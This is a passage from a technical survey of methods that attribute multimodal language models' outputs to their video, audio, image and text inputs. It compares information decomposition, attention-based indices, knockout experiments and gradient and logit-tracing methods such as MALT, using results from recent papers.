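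Synergy was also the component that correlated most strongly with accuracy on two of the benchmarks, MMBench and POPE (rank correlations of about 0.75 across models). Model families differed consistently, with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL showing relatively high synergy and Gemma 3 depending more on text alone.

### Sound and video under a fixed question

PID has many more components with three inputs than with two. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the question fixed and decomposing only what video and audio add to it, I(Y; video, audio | text). The paper tests three models on questions about music videos. Some questions depend mainly on the sound, and some require both sound and video. The table shows the results for two of the models.

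| Model and questions | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5, sound | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 51.6% | 25.4% |
| VITA-1.5, both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Even on questions written to require both video and audio, synergy makes up only 10–13% of the information in the three models, which Fang and colleagues call a "sensory synergy bottleneck". Video dominates. Consistent with this, swapping in another example's video reduced accuracy more than swapping in its audio.

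Estimated redundancy never exceeded 0.005. This is surprising for music videos, where seeing a violin and hearing one would often support the same answer, and it raises some doubt about the estimates.

The table also shows that these components are a poor guide to accuracy. VITA-1.5 has almost the same unique audio information and synergy on both sets of questions, but removing the audio lowers its accuracy by 26 points on one set and by less than 2 on the other. PID here measures information about the model's own answer, which may be wrong, so audio can change many answers without making more of them correct.

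### Information the model may not use

The main objection to PID is that information can be present in a model's inputs or internal vectors without the model using it. Wenderoth and colleagues argue that PID describes the dataset more than the model's behaviour. For example, the model that copies the report ignores the image, yet the image's vector still predicts the output perfectly. PID computed from the vectors therefore gives full redundancy, as it would for a model that averages the two.

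Amit and colleagues' own tests suggest the same problem. When they replaced the text with meaningless filler, its measured contribution fell only from 57% to 52%, although their discussion describes this change as an increase. It seems unlikely that filler could provide half of the information useful for answering a question. *GeoPID* (2026) also measures information directly in internal representations, using the rank of the matrices that hold them, so its results need a separate check that the model uses that information.

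Fang and colleagues address this by using the model's predictions. To find out what the image provides alone, they replace the text's vectors with random noise of the same average and spread, then record the model's answer. Xiu and colleagues do the same. This method correctly gives the image no credit in the copying model, because the output no longer follows the image once noise replaces the report.

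The drawback of this reply is that the result now depends on how the model reacts to noise, as it would with any other stand-in. The theory also assumes that all the quantities come from a single distribution. For the copying model, the real data imply that the image predicts the output perfectly, while the noise test implies that it doesn't predict it at all. When the two conflict like this, some of the four components may be negative.

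Xiu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing the image. Models with higher synergy tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two benchmarks. This correlation is partly expected by definition, because removing the image removes U(image) + S, and U(image) was small. Xiu and colleagues describe their components as correlational and specific to the noise they used.

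## Attention mass per modality

A modality's attention mass is the total attention that its tokens receive. A transformer computes attention weights anyway, so a researcher can measure attention mass by running the model once on the intact input. This seems to avoid the stand-ins and credit rules that the other methods need. Claims that multimodal models neglect images often rest on attention mass.

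### From weights to a score

Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights side by side. Let a(t, j) be the weight that position t places on position j, averaged over the chosen heads and layers. The attention mass of modality m at position t is then

r(t, m) = Σ a(t, j), summed over all tokens j of modality m.

Papers measure attention at different positions and layers. *DyCo-RL* (2026) uses the last layer at every step of the answer. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) uses only the final token, from which the model predicts the next word, and reports each layer separately. *Don't Blink* (2026) averages over a set of layers that varies by model. All three average over heads.

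Which modality receives more attention can depend on the layer measured. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) gave models four worked examples, each with an image and text, and measured the attention per token. Text received more in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but in Gemma-3-12B the modality that received more alternated between layers.

The result also depends on what counts as text. *DyCo-RL* includes the words the model has already generated. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves those words out and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Suppose a word late in an answer places 50% of its attention on earlier words of the answer, 30% on the question and 20% on the image. The image's share is 20% if generated words count as text and 40% if they are left out.

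### Attention per token

Wu and colleagues define two indices that take the number of tokens into account. A_T and A_O are the attention masses of the text and of the other modality, and |T| and |O| are their numbers of tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) is

MDI = (A_T / |T|) / (A_O / |O|),

and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) is

AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [|T| / (|T| + |O|)].

An MDI above 1 means the average text token receives more attention than the average token of the other modality. An AEI above 1 means text's share of attention exceeds its share of tokens.

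Suppose an input has 10 text tokens and 90 image tokens, and each modality receives half the attention. Each text token gets 5% on average and each image token about 0.56%, so the MDI is 9. The AEI is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Both indices indicate text dominance, although the image receives as much attention as the text. If the encoder had divided the same image into 990 tokens and the attention were still split equally, the MDI would be 99.

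The same thing happens in real models. The table shows averages for the last two layers.

| Model and input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Attention on the other tokens | MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 50.9% | 157.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 | 3,584 | 54.4% | 33.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 117 | 576 | 28.4% | 15.63 |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 67 | 33 | 7.6% | 3.52 |
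| Qwen2-Audio-7B, speech | 71 | 80 | 49.3% | 1.16 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 | 25 | 14.0% | 0.20 |

The MDI and the attention mass disagree on which modality Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GraphGPT attend to more. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MDI favours text by a factor of 33, but images receive most of the attention. In GraphGPT, the MDI of 0.20 favours the graph, but the text receives 86% of the attention.

Even the averaging affects the size of the MDI. Dividing Qwen's average attention masses by its average token counts gives about 25. Wu and colleagues get 33 because they first compute the attention per token for each example, then average over examples. (Their main table also lists a late-layer MDI of 28.39 for another model, Kimi-VL, but the attention figures in their appendix imply about 2.8.)

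Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically grows in deeper layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, MDI rises from 2.26 in the first two layers to 21.12 in the middle two and 33.10 in the last two. In the 72-billion-parameter version, however, it peaks at 92.21 in the middle and falls to 24.46 at the end. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the images' share of attention mass falls from 83% in the first two layers to 28% in the last two, so the dominant modality changes from image to text.

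### Copying tokens without adding information

Wu and colleagues suspected that the large number of non-text tokens causes the imbalance, because many of them carry overlapping information. To test this, they kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times.

| Model | MDI, original | MDI, five copies | MDI, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
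| ChatTS-14B | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT-7B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

GraphGPT changes from graph-dominant to text-dominant, although the copies add no new content. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to dilution, in which attention spreads more thinly over more tokens.

The experiment shows that the MDI depends strongly on the number of tokens, but not that the model relied less on the graph. The published AEI values and token counts imply that the graph's share of total attention rose from 14% to about 19% with ten copies. The time series' share in ChatTS also rose, from about 8% to 12%.

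The MDI can rise without any shift of attention between modalities. For example, if a model has two heads, and one attends only to the 10 text tokens and the other only to the 90 image tokens, each modality gets half the attention and the MDI is 9. If the input instead contains ten copies of the image, the image head spreads its attention over 900 tokens. Each modality still gets half, but the MDI is now 90.

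Removing tokens has the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues deleted 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and tested it on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult image-based questions from many academic subjects.

| Image tokens kept | Late-layer MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| 10%, chosen by attention in the image encoder | 3.46 | 33.70% |

The MDI is almost the same for the two reduced inputs, but accuracy differs by more than three percentage points. A lower MDI therefore doesn't mean the model uses the image better.

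### Attention compared with removing the image

Wu and colleagues tested whether a high MDI means that a model is ignoring the image. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's MDI and compared each group's accuracy with and without the image. If a high MDI does mean this, removing the image should change accuracy least in the group with the highest MDI.

The image affected accuracy most in the group where attention was most skewed toward the text. In that group, which had the highest MDI (6.0–15.6), accuracy was 30% with the image and 10% without it. In the group with the lowest MDI (0.7–1.8), accuracy was 15% with the image and 20% without it.

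Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model attending too little to images when it needs them. But the 20-point drop shows that the model was using the images in that group, despite the high MDI. A simpler explanation is that attention per token is a poor measure of how much the model uses each modality.

The evidence is limited. Wu and colleagues caution that it comes from one model and one benchmark. The reported accuracies are also multiples of five percentage points, as they would be if each group had only 20 questions.

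### Why a token can get attention without having much influence

An attention layer adds Σ αₚvₚ to a position's vector, so a token's effect depends on the size and direction of its value vector vₚ as well as on its attention weight αₚ. Suppose an image patch has a weight of 0.6 and a word has a weight of 0.4. At a weight of 1, the patch's value vector would raise the logit for pneumonia by 0.5, and the word's would raise it by 5. At their actual weights, the patch adds 0.3 to the logit and the word adds 2, so the word has almost seven times the effect despite getting less attention.

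If the word's value vector pointed the opposite way, the word would lower the logit by 2 with the same attention weight. The weights are also the same for every candidate answer, as Cascone and colleagues note, so a patch's weight can't show whether the patch supports "pneumonia" or "healthy".

Some tokens receive a lot of attention but carry little information. Researchers call them attention sinks, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines them by this mismatch. A common example is the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

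Images also have attention sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same few patches, mostly in the background, whether it was processing "knife" or "cup". The researchers identified these patches by their internal vectors, which had the same extreme values as the beginning-of-text token in two of their thousands of dimensions.

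Blocking the text from reading the sink patches barely changed performance, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen image patches caused a large drop. The sinks' weighted value vectors, αₚvₚ, were also much smaller than those of other patches, despite the sinks' high weights. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the sink patches' vectors are nearly identical across images when they enter the language model, with a similarity above 0.95, so they can carry little information about any particular image.

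Attention sinks can make a modality's share look too high or too low. Suppose the beginning-of-text token receives 50% of the attention, the question 10% and the image 40%. The image's share is 40% if we count the beginning-of-text token as text and 80% if we leave it out. If three quarters of the image's attention goes to sink patches, leaving those out as well lowers its share to 50%.

Attention on sinks is not simply wasted, though. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other image patches. Doing this only in heads that already focused on image content raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA from 62.0 to 63.5, but doing it in all heads left the model unable to answer. This may be because a head can use a sink to avoid adding unwanted information.

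Averaging over heads is also a problem because heads that attend to the image may not affect the answer. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They disabled many groups of heads by replacing the image information those heads read with an average, then fitted a linear equation that predicted the answer's logit from which heads were intact.

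In every model, the equation explained at least 77% of the variation on average, but a head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image yet contributed little. A plain average of attention over heads gives these early heads the same weight as heads that contribute more.

### Image information that arrives through text

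Even a correct measure of the information the final token takes directly from the image could miss most of the image's influence. Suppose the question tokens attend to the image in the middle layers, and the final token then attends only to those question tokens. The final token's attention to the image would be zero, although the answer might depend entirely on the image.

Researchers test for this with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions. They set those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding weights become zero and the rest are rescaled to sum to one. Three studies from 2026 blocked attention to the visual input from either the final positions or the text.

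*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on short videos, each with a correct description and a slightly altered one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name objects, locate them and describe their relative positions. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) asked three models whether a request was safe given an image. The images came in pairs that differed in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one of them. The paper measured how much of the difference in the model's output between the safe and unsafe images remained after blocking.

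| Study | Final or answer tokens can't read the visual input | Text can't read the visual input |
|---|---|---|
| Testa and colleagues | Accuracy changes by −1.4 to +0.3 points | Accuracy falls by 5.1–15.5 points |
| Salazar and colleagues, natural photographs | Accuracy changes by −1.5 to +3.6 points | Accuracy falls by 2.7–34.9 points |
| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | At least 92% of the difference remains | 24–56% of the difference remains |

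In all three studies, the models could do almost as well when the final positions had no direct access to the image or video. In Testa and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67% on spatial descriptions with the video and 54% without it. Its accuracy fell to about 55% when the prompt's text could not attend to the video, which suggests that nearly all the benefit of the video had passed through the text. The most important words were generally in the two descriptions, not in the instruction to choose between them.

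Small changes in accuracy can hide larger changes in behaviour. Preventing the answer tokens from attending to the video changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but it changed up to 8.4% of the individual predictions. Accuracy changed less because some wrong answers became right while some right answers became wrong.

Like other forms of ablation, blocking also has the weakness that the model may switch to a route it would not normally use. Salazar and colleagues checked for this by running the model on two images with the same question but different answers. In one run, they replaced the vectors at all text positions with those from the other run. If the prediction changes to the other image's answer, the model is getting the image's content from the text positions; if it stays the same, the content is coming from the image tokens.

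| Task | Follows the text positions | Follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photograph | 3% | 97% |
| Describe relative positions in a photograph | 91% | 9% |
| Locate an object in a photograph | 90% | 10% |
| Locate a shape in a simple drawing | 0% | 100% |

When naming objects, the model normally read the image directly, but blocking that route did not reduce its accuracy because the text positions also held enough information about the image to answer. Salazar and colleagues conclude that blocking can show what a model is able to do rather than what it usually does.

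The usual route also depended on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the text positions to name objects. So the final token's attention to the image may be informative for one prompt and misleading for another, even with the same image and task.

These results suggest another explanation for the high MDIs in late layers. Wu and colleagues measure attention from the generated words to the original input, but in many tasks the text already contains information from the image by those layers. Some of the attention they count as attention to text may therefore be attention to image content. This might also explain why the image mattered most for questions with a high MDI, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

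### What attention scores are still good for

Researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions before current multimodal models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied networks that classify text and answer questions. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction.

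Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights had been separated from the network that learned to compute the original ones, and that one explanation does not rule out another. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people expect from an explanation. Wu and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace in warning that the MDI and AEI are not causal measures of a modality's importance.

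Attention is more useful for choosing between tokens of the same modality. Kim and colleagues measured how much each image token contributed to the answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that this correlated with its attention weight at 0.70, although many tokens with high weights were unnecessary. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked text tokens from attending to selected image tokens in the same model. Performance fell considerably when the blocked tokens had high attention, but changed little when they had low attention.

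Attention is useful for reducing the compute needed to run a model. When Wu and colleagues kept only the half of the video tokens that received the most attention, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64% on a video benchmark, compared with 58% for a random half and 61% for the full video.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used two measures of how concentrated or scattered attention was over the image. Neither measure correlated with whether the answer was right (correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 over 3,090 examples). But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, so the models did need information from those patches.

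Attention can also help researchers find and fix faults if they examine the right positions. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied 59 cases in which a model recognised a hazard in an image but still judged the request safe. The text tokens after the image attended less to the hazardous region in these cases. Increasing their attention to the image tokens that would push the verdict most towards "unsafe" corrected 32 of the 59 verdicts. Amplifying all the image tokens corrected at most 18, so raising the image's total attention mass was less effective than directing attention to the right tokens.

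Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use attention to rank tokens but not to divide credit between modalities. They score tokens by combining the attention weights with the value vectors, and subtract each modality's average value vector so that the scores reflect what distinguishes a token from others in the same modality. They set the balance between image and text by masking each modality in turn and computing its Shapley value from the change in the response's probability. They then rescale the image scores to match that balance, which leaves the ranking of the image tokens unchanged.

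## Gradients and tracing the output back to its inputs

Unlike attention weights, gradients can show which candidate answer a modality supports. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which a chosen output f, such as the logit for "pneumonia", changes as the input value xᵢ changes. A researcher can compute the gradients for all inputs with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### When a zero gradient hides an influence

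Gradients depend on the units of the inputs, so a gradient for a pixel and a gradient for a word are hard to compare. Gradient × input removes the units by multiplying the two:

gᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The earlier model computes its pneumonia logit as 10 × opacity + 3 × symptoms, so its gradients are 10 and 3. For the patient with an opacity of 0.6 and a symptom score of 0.9, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 for the X-ray and 2.7 for the notes. Replacing each input with zero lowers the logit by the same amounts, so gradient × input implicitly compares each input with a stand-in value of zero.

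This match breaks down when the model isn't linear. Suppose the X-ray adds 8 × opacity to the logit up to an opacity of 0.5, and a constant 4 above that. At an opacity of 0.8, a small change in opacity doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero and the X-ray gets no credit, even though a black X-ray would lower the logit by 4. Such an input is called saturated.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, address this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a stand-in r to the real input x:

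IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + a(x − r)) da.

On the path from an opacity of 0 to 0.8, the gradient is 8 for the first 62.5% and 0 for the rest. Its average is 5, and 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is the correct drop. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(r), but we again have to choose the stand-in. If the path starts from an average X-ray with an opacity of 0.5, the gradient is 0 all the way and the X-ray's score is 0. The path also passes through half-faded X-rays that the model never saw in training.

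### Pooling at the fusion layer

Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, used gradient × input to compare modalities in four networks that control a simulated household robot. At each step, the network receives a camera frame, written instructions and the robot's previous action, and it chooses the next action. The researchers take the scores where the modalities enter the fusion layer. Each modality is a vector of features at that point, and they pool its scores into

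α = √(Σ gᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the features of that modality. Dividing by the total over all three modalities gives the share.

The pooling rule can change which modality ranks higher. Suppose four image features score 1 each, while one instruction feature scores 3 and the others score 0. Adding absolute values gives the image 4 and the instructions 3, but the formula above gives the image 2 and the instructions 3. Jain and colleagues prefer the formula because it reduces the weight of many tiny scores. They don't divide by the number of features because they want the share to reflect how many features the design gives each modality.

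They also measured the shares before training, when the networks had random weights.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Fairly balanced, image ahead |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Instructions slightly ahead |
| ET | Mostly previous action and image | Image far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Fairly balanced, image ahead |

Even an untrained network has modality shares, so part of any share comes from the architecture. Few studies of modality shares include an untrained network as a control, though it takes little compute and would be useful for other methods too.

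*MAEA* uses the gradient of the chosen action's probability p, which equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It is the same for all modalities, so it doesn't change their shares for a single decision. But *MAEA* averages the attributions across decisions before converting them to percentages, so a very confident decision can count about 1/25 as much as an uncertain one.

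In *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify videos by their sound and pictures, adding a penalty for unequal gradient × input shares. With the penalty, the ratio of sound to pictures went from 74:26 to 50:50, while accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.0%. With a stronger training method, the ratio went from 57:43 to 50:50 and accuracy from 49.4% to 49.3%.

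The model may have started using the video more without gaining anything from it, or only the score may have changed. If two video features always have the same value, adding 5 to the weight of one and subtracting 5 from the weight of the other leaves every output unchanged, but can raise the pooled video score considerably. Accuracy on intact videos can't distinguish the two explanations, but measuring how much the outputs change when the video is removed, both before and after this training, would help.

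### Relevance propagation and ALTI-Logit

Gradient × input works poorly for two operations that transformers use in every layer. One is multiplication, where it counts the output twice. If the output is 3 × 4 = 12, each factor's gradient is the other factor, so each factor gets a score of 12 and the scores add up to 24.

When a model uses normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, the gradient × input scores may add up to almost nothing even when the inputs determine the answer. The sum of these scores over all the inputs is the rate at which the output changes when every input grows in proportion, and normalisation cancels much of that growth.

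Relevance propagation avoids both problems by treating the logit as a fixed amount of credit and passing it backward, one operation at a time. If a unit computes 2 + 6 = 8, its inputs receive a quarter and three quarters of its credit. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts this idea to transformers. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant and splits the credit for a product equally between the two terms being multiplied. In attention, half the credit goes to the value vectors and a quarter each to the queries and keys, from which the model computes its attention weights. Cascone and colleagues point out that AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't preserve the total credit, so the final scores may not add up to the logit.

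ALTI-Logit, by Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2023), splits a logit into one term for each addition the layers made to the last position's vector. This works because the vector is the sum of those additions and the logit is a dot product with it. For the additions made by attention, ALTI-Logit estimates how much each input position had already mixed into the vectors that attention read. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position on its own. ALTI-Logit keeps the MLPs' terms separate and does not assign them to any modality.

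### MALT, step by step

Cascone and colleagues' own method is called MALT, for "Multimodal Attribution via Logit Tracing". They built it for models that write captions for videos with sound, and it works on one word at a time:

1. Run the model on the video and the finished caption. Record every attention weight, every normalisation factor and every MLP gate, which is a multiplier that controls how much of a signal passes through. Treat all of these as constants from now on.
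2. Start at the last layer with the word's logit, w(y)·x.
3. Move back one layer at a time, following the position that predicts the word. At each MLP, split the credit for a product equally between its factors.
4. At each attention step, credit position p with c(p) = αₚ(R·vₚ), added up over the heads. R is the vector that converts the attention output into its effect on the logit.
5. Add up c(p) over all layers and over all positions of the same source.

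Step 4 repeats the earlier calculation of what a patch and a word add to the logit, for every head and layer. The result is

ℓ(y) = C(video) + C(audio) + C(prompt) + C(generated text) + C(non-source) + E.

Contributions can be negative, meaning that a source can lower a word's logit. The non-source term covers the fixed opening of the prompt, before the first video or audio token, and the constant biases that some models add to all value vectors. E is the direct contribution of the predicting position's own starting vector. Over 74,771 words and word pieces, the terms reproduced the logit with an average error of 0.11%.

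Cascone and colleagues applied MALT to nine models' captions of 300 videos, again separating words for a sound from words for its source. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, video supplied 41% of the logit for source words and audio supplied 5%. For sound words, video supplied 26% and audio 9%. Video contributed more than audio in total in all nine models, but in most of them it did not contribute more per position.

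The percentages depend on the equal split in step 3, which is a convention. Giving all the credit to either factor also reproduces the logit. Between these two extremes, the share of generated text for sound words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B ranges from 5% to 28%, and the non-source share from 59% to 23%. Video's share stayed above audio's throughout, so the ranking of the two is safer to report than the percentages.

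A drawback of holding the attention weights fixed is that it probably makes text look less important than it is in tasks where the question determines where to look. When someone asks "What colour is the car?", the word "car" may direct the model's attention to the right part of the photograph. MALT credits the patches there, but not the word for directing attention to them. AttnLRP gives the queries and keys some credit for directing attention.

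### How well the methods agree with ablation

Cascone and colleagues compared MALT with four other methods on three of the models. For each word, they measured how much the logit fell when they replaced the audio with silence or the video with black frames. A method agrees with ablation if it gives the higher score to the modality whose removal lowers the logit more.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
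|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 86% | 79% | 59% |
| Gradient × input | 51% | 59% | 52% |
| AttnLRP | 91% | 79% | 58% |
| ALTI-Logit | 90% | 83% | 59% |
| MALT | 91% | 82% | 57% |

Attention mass scores fairly well here only because video usually has the larger effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, removing the video had the larger effect for 464 of 543 words, so a method that always answered "video" would score 85%. Cascone and colleagues therefore also averaged the agreement on video-dominant words with the agreement on audio-dominant ones, which gives any constant answer 50%. On this balanced measure, MALT scored 76%, AttnLRP 75%, ALTI-Logit 71%, gradient × input 58% and the versions of attention 50–55%. In VideoLLaMA2.1, MALT and AttnLRP each scored 74%, ALTI-Logit 61% and attention 50–52%.

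No method worked on MiniCPM-o 4.5. Removing the sound had the larger effect for 223 of its 547 words, but MALT, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit identified only 1–6% of those 223. The ablation may be partly responsible, since silence is not a neutral replacement for sound in this model. But MALT's balanced agreement was still only 49% when white noise replaced silence, so silence alone does not explain the disagreement.

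The tracing methods do better on a test that doesn't depend on silence or black frames. Cascone and colleagues swapped the soundtracks within 25 pairs of clips, so that a video of a frog, for example, had the sound of typing. If the caption mentions typing, the audio should contribute more to that word.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100% | 96% | 100% |
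| ALTI-Logit | 100% | 81% | 80% |
| MALT | 100% | 96% | 90% |

The table shows how often each method scored audio above video for words about the event that could only be heard. The samples are small (43, 26 and 20 words). For words about the event on screen, all three methods almost always scored video above audio. So the tracing methods can track which modality holds the evidence even in MiniCPM-o 4.5, where they don't predict the effect of ablation.

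The methods also differ in how much of the logit they account for. The next table gives the median for each model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2% | −2% | 4% |
| AttnLRP | 19% | 18% | 33% |
| ALTI-Logit | 54% | 35% | 12% |
| MALT, without bias terms | 63% | 24% | 100% |
| MALT, bias terms | 37% | 76% | 0% |

Gradient × input scores add up to almost zero, as expected if normalisation cancels their sum. MALT's scores add up to the whole logit in every model, but partly because they include the remainder as a separate term. In VideoLLaMA2.1, three quarters of the logit comes from constants that belong to no modality, and ALTI-Logit assigns more of the logit to input positions than MALT does. An exact sum is useful for keeping track of the logit, but Cascone and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish faithfulness.

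### Compensation

Running MALT on the altered input as well shows where a change in the logit comes from. For source words in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the average contributions changed as follows.

| Contribution | Sound replaced with silence | Video replaced with black frames |
|---|---|---|
| Video | +0.69 | −7.02 |
| Audio | −0.66 | +3.17 |
| Prompt | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Generated text | +0.12 | +1.36 |
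| Non-source | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Logit | +0.06 | −3.30 |

Replacing the audio with silence lowered the audio contribution by 0.66, but the video contribution rose by about as much, so the logit hardly moved. Because of this compensation, someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the sound had no influence on words such as "baby". Replacing the video with black frames lowered its contribution by 7.02, but the logit fell by less than half of that because audio and the words already written contributed more.

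Compensation was common across the nine models. Replacing the video with black frames raised the average audio contribution in almost every model, and replacing the audio with silence raised the video contribution in six. Both changes raised the contribution of generated text in all nine, probably because the caption was written when the original input was available and still describes it.

Tracing and ablation can therefore give different answers and both be correct. Tracing measures what each source added to the logit in the actual run, while ablation measures how the logit changes when a source is removed and the rest of the model reacts. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnosis would stay the same if a scan failed needs ablation. A doctor who wants to know which evidence the model used for this diagnosis needs something closer to a trace.

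Shapley values partly reconcile MALT and ablation, because they also count the effect of removing the sound when the video is already gone and can't compensate. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the sign of MALT's audio contribution, which shows whether audio helped, matched the sign of the ablation effect for only 48% of words but the sign of the Shapley value for 95%. The sizes matched less well, with a correlation of 0.48 for Shapley values and 0.82 for ablation. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, MALT's sign agreed with the Shapley value for 31% of words, compared with 44% for ablation. The joint effect of silence and black frames in that model differed from the sum of their separate effects by a median of 19 logit units, compared with about 3.5 in the other two models.

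### The layer at which the trace stops

Later layers mix the modalities, so image information can reach the final token through question tokens, as the blocking experiments showed. A trace that stops at those question tokens attributes to the text everything the final token received from them. Continuing the trace back to the input attributes much or all of that contribution to the image.

MALT stops at the positions that the final token attends to, so its scores don't show where the information at those positions came from. AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit trace the output all the way back to the input, but they require additional rules or estimates.

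In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this can make. They adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model for video, sound and text, to predict the brain activity of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. A linear readout predicts activity in 1,000 brain regions from the layer 32 vectors at video, audio and transcript positions.

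The researchers replaced each modality's input vectors with their average, in all eight combinations of replaced and intact modalities, and computed exact Shapley values. They did this separately for the readout's three groups of positions. This gives a three-by-three table. One entry, for example, is the share of the prediction that came from the video but reached the readout at audio positions.

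In the adapted model, 15.3% of the prediction came from information read at another modality's positions, up from 8.9% before the adaptation. Video information read at audio positions accounted for 7.5% of the prediction, and audio information read at video positions for 3.9%. Labelling these two flows by position would shift a net 3.6 percentage points of credit from video to audio, because the errors partly cancel.

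The attribution to the original inputs agrees with anatomy. Video accounted for 72.5% of the prediction in early visual cortex, and audio accounted for 72.9% in auditory cortex. Using averages of real input or vectors from another part of the programme as stand-ins gave nearly identical maps.

Ying and colleagues' figure of 15.3% applies only to one layer of one model, with one readout. Labeling modality by token position would be badly wrong for Salazar and colleagues' questions about where objects are, because the model usually took the image's content from the text positions.

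### Correcting for differences between image and text tokens

Mixing matters even more when a model reasons in words before it answers, because the final answer may draw on the image mostly through that reasoning. VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, follows these indirect routes. It first gives every pair of tokens a score W for how much the earlier one contributes to the later one. It then adds up all the paths between them:

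R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

W is a matrix of the pairwise scores, scaled so that the largest is about 1, and γ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose γ = 1 and a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to the reasoning word "badge", which contributes 0.6 to the answer. The patch's total is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

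Image and text tokens pose a further problem, because methods developed for text tend to rank text tokens higher. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two earlier methods put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters and punctuation took many of the places. This is why VTRACE subtracts each modality's average value vector before computing W and rescales the image scores at the end. The scaling factor is

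λ = [s / (1 − s)] × (total text score / total image score),

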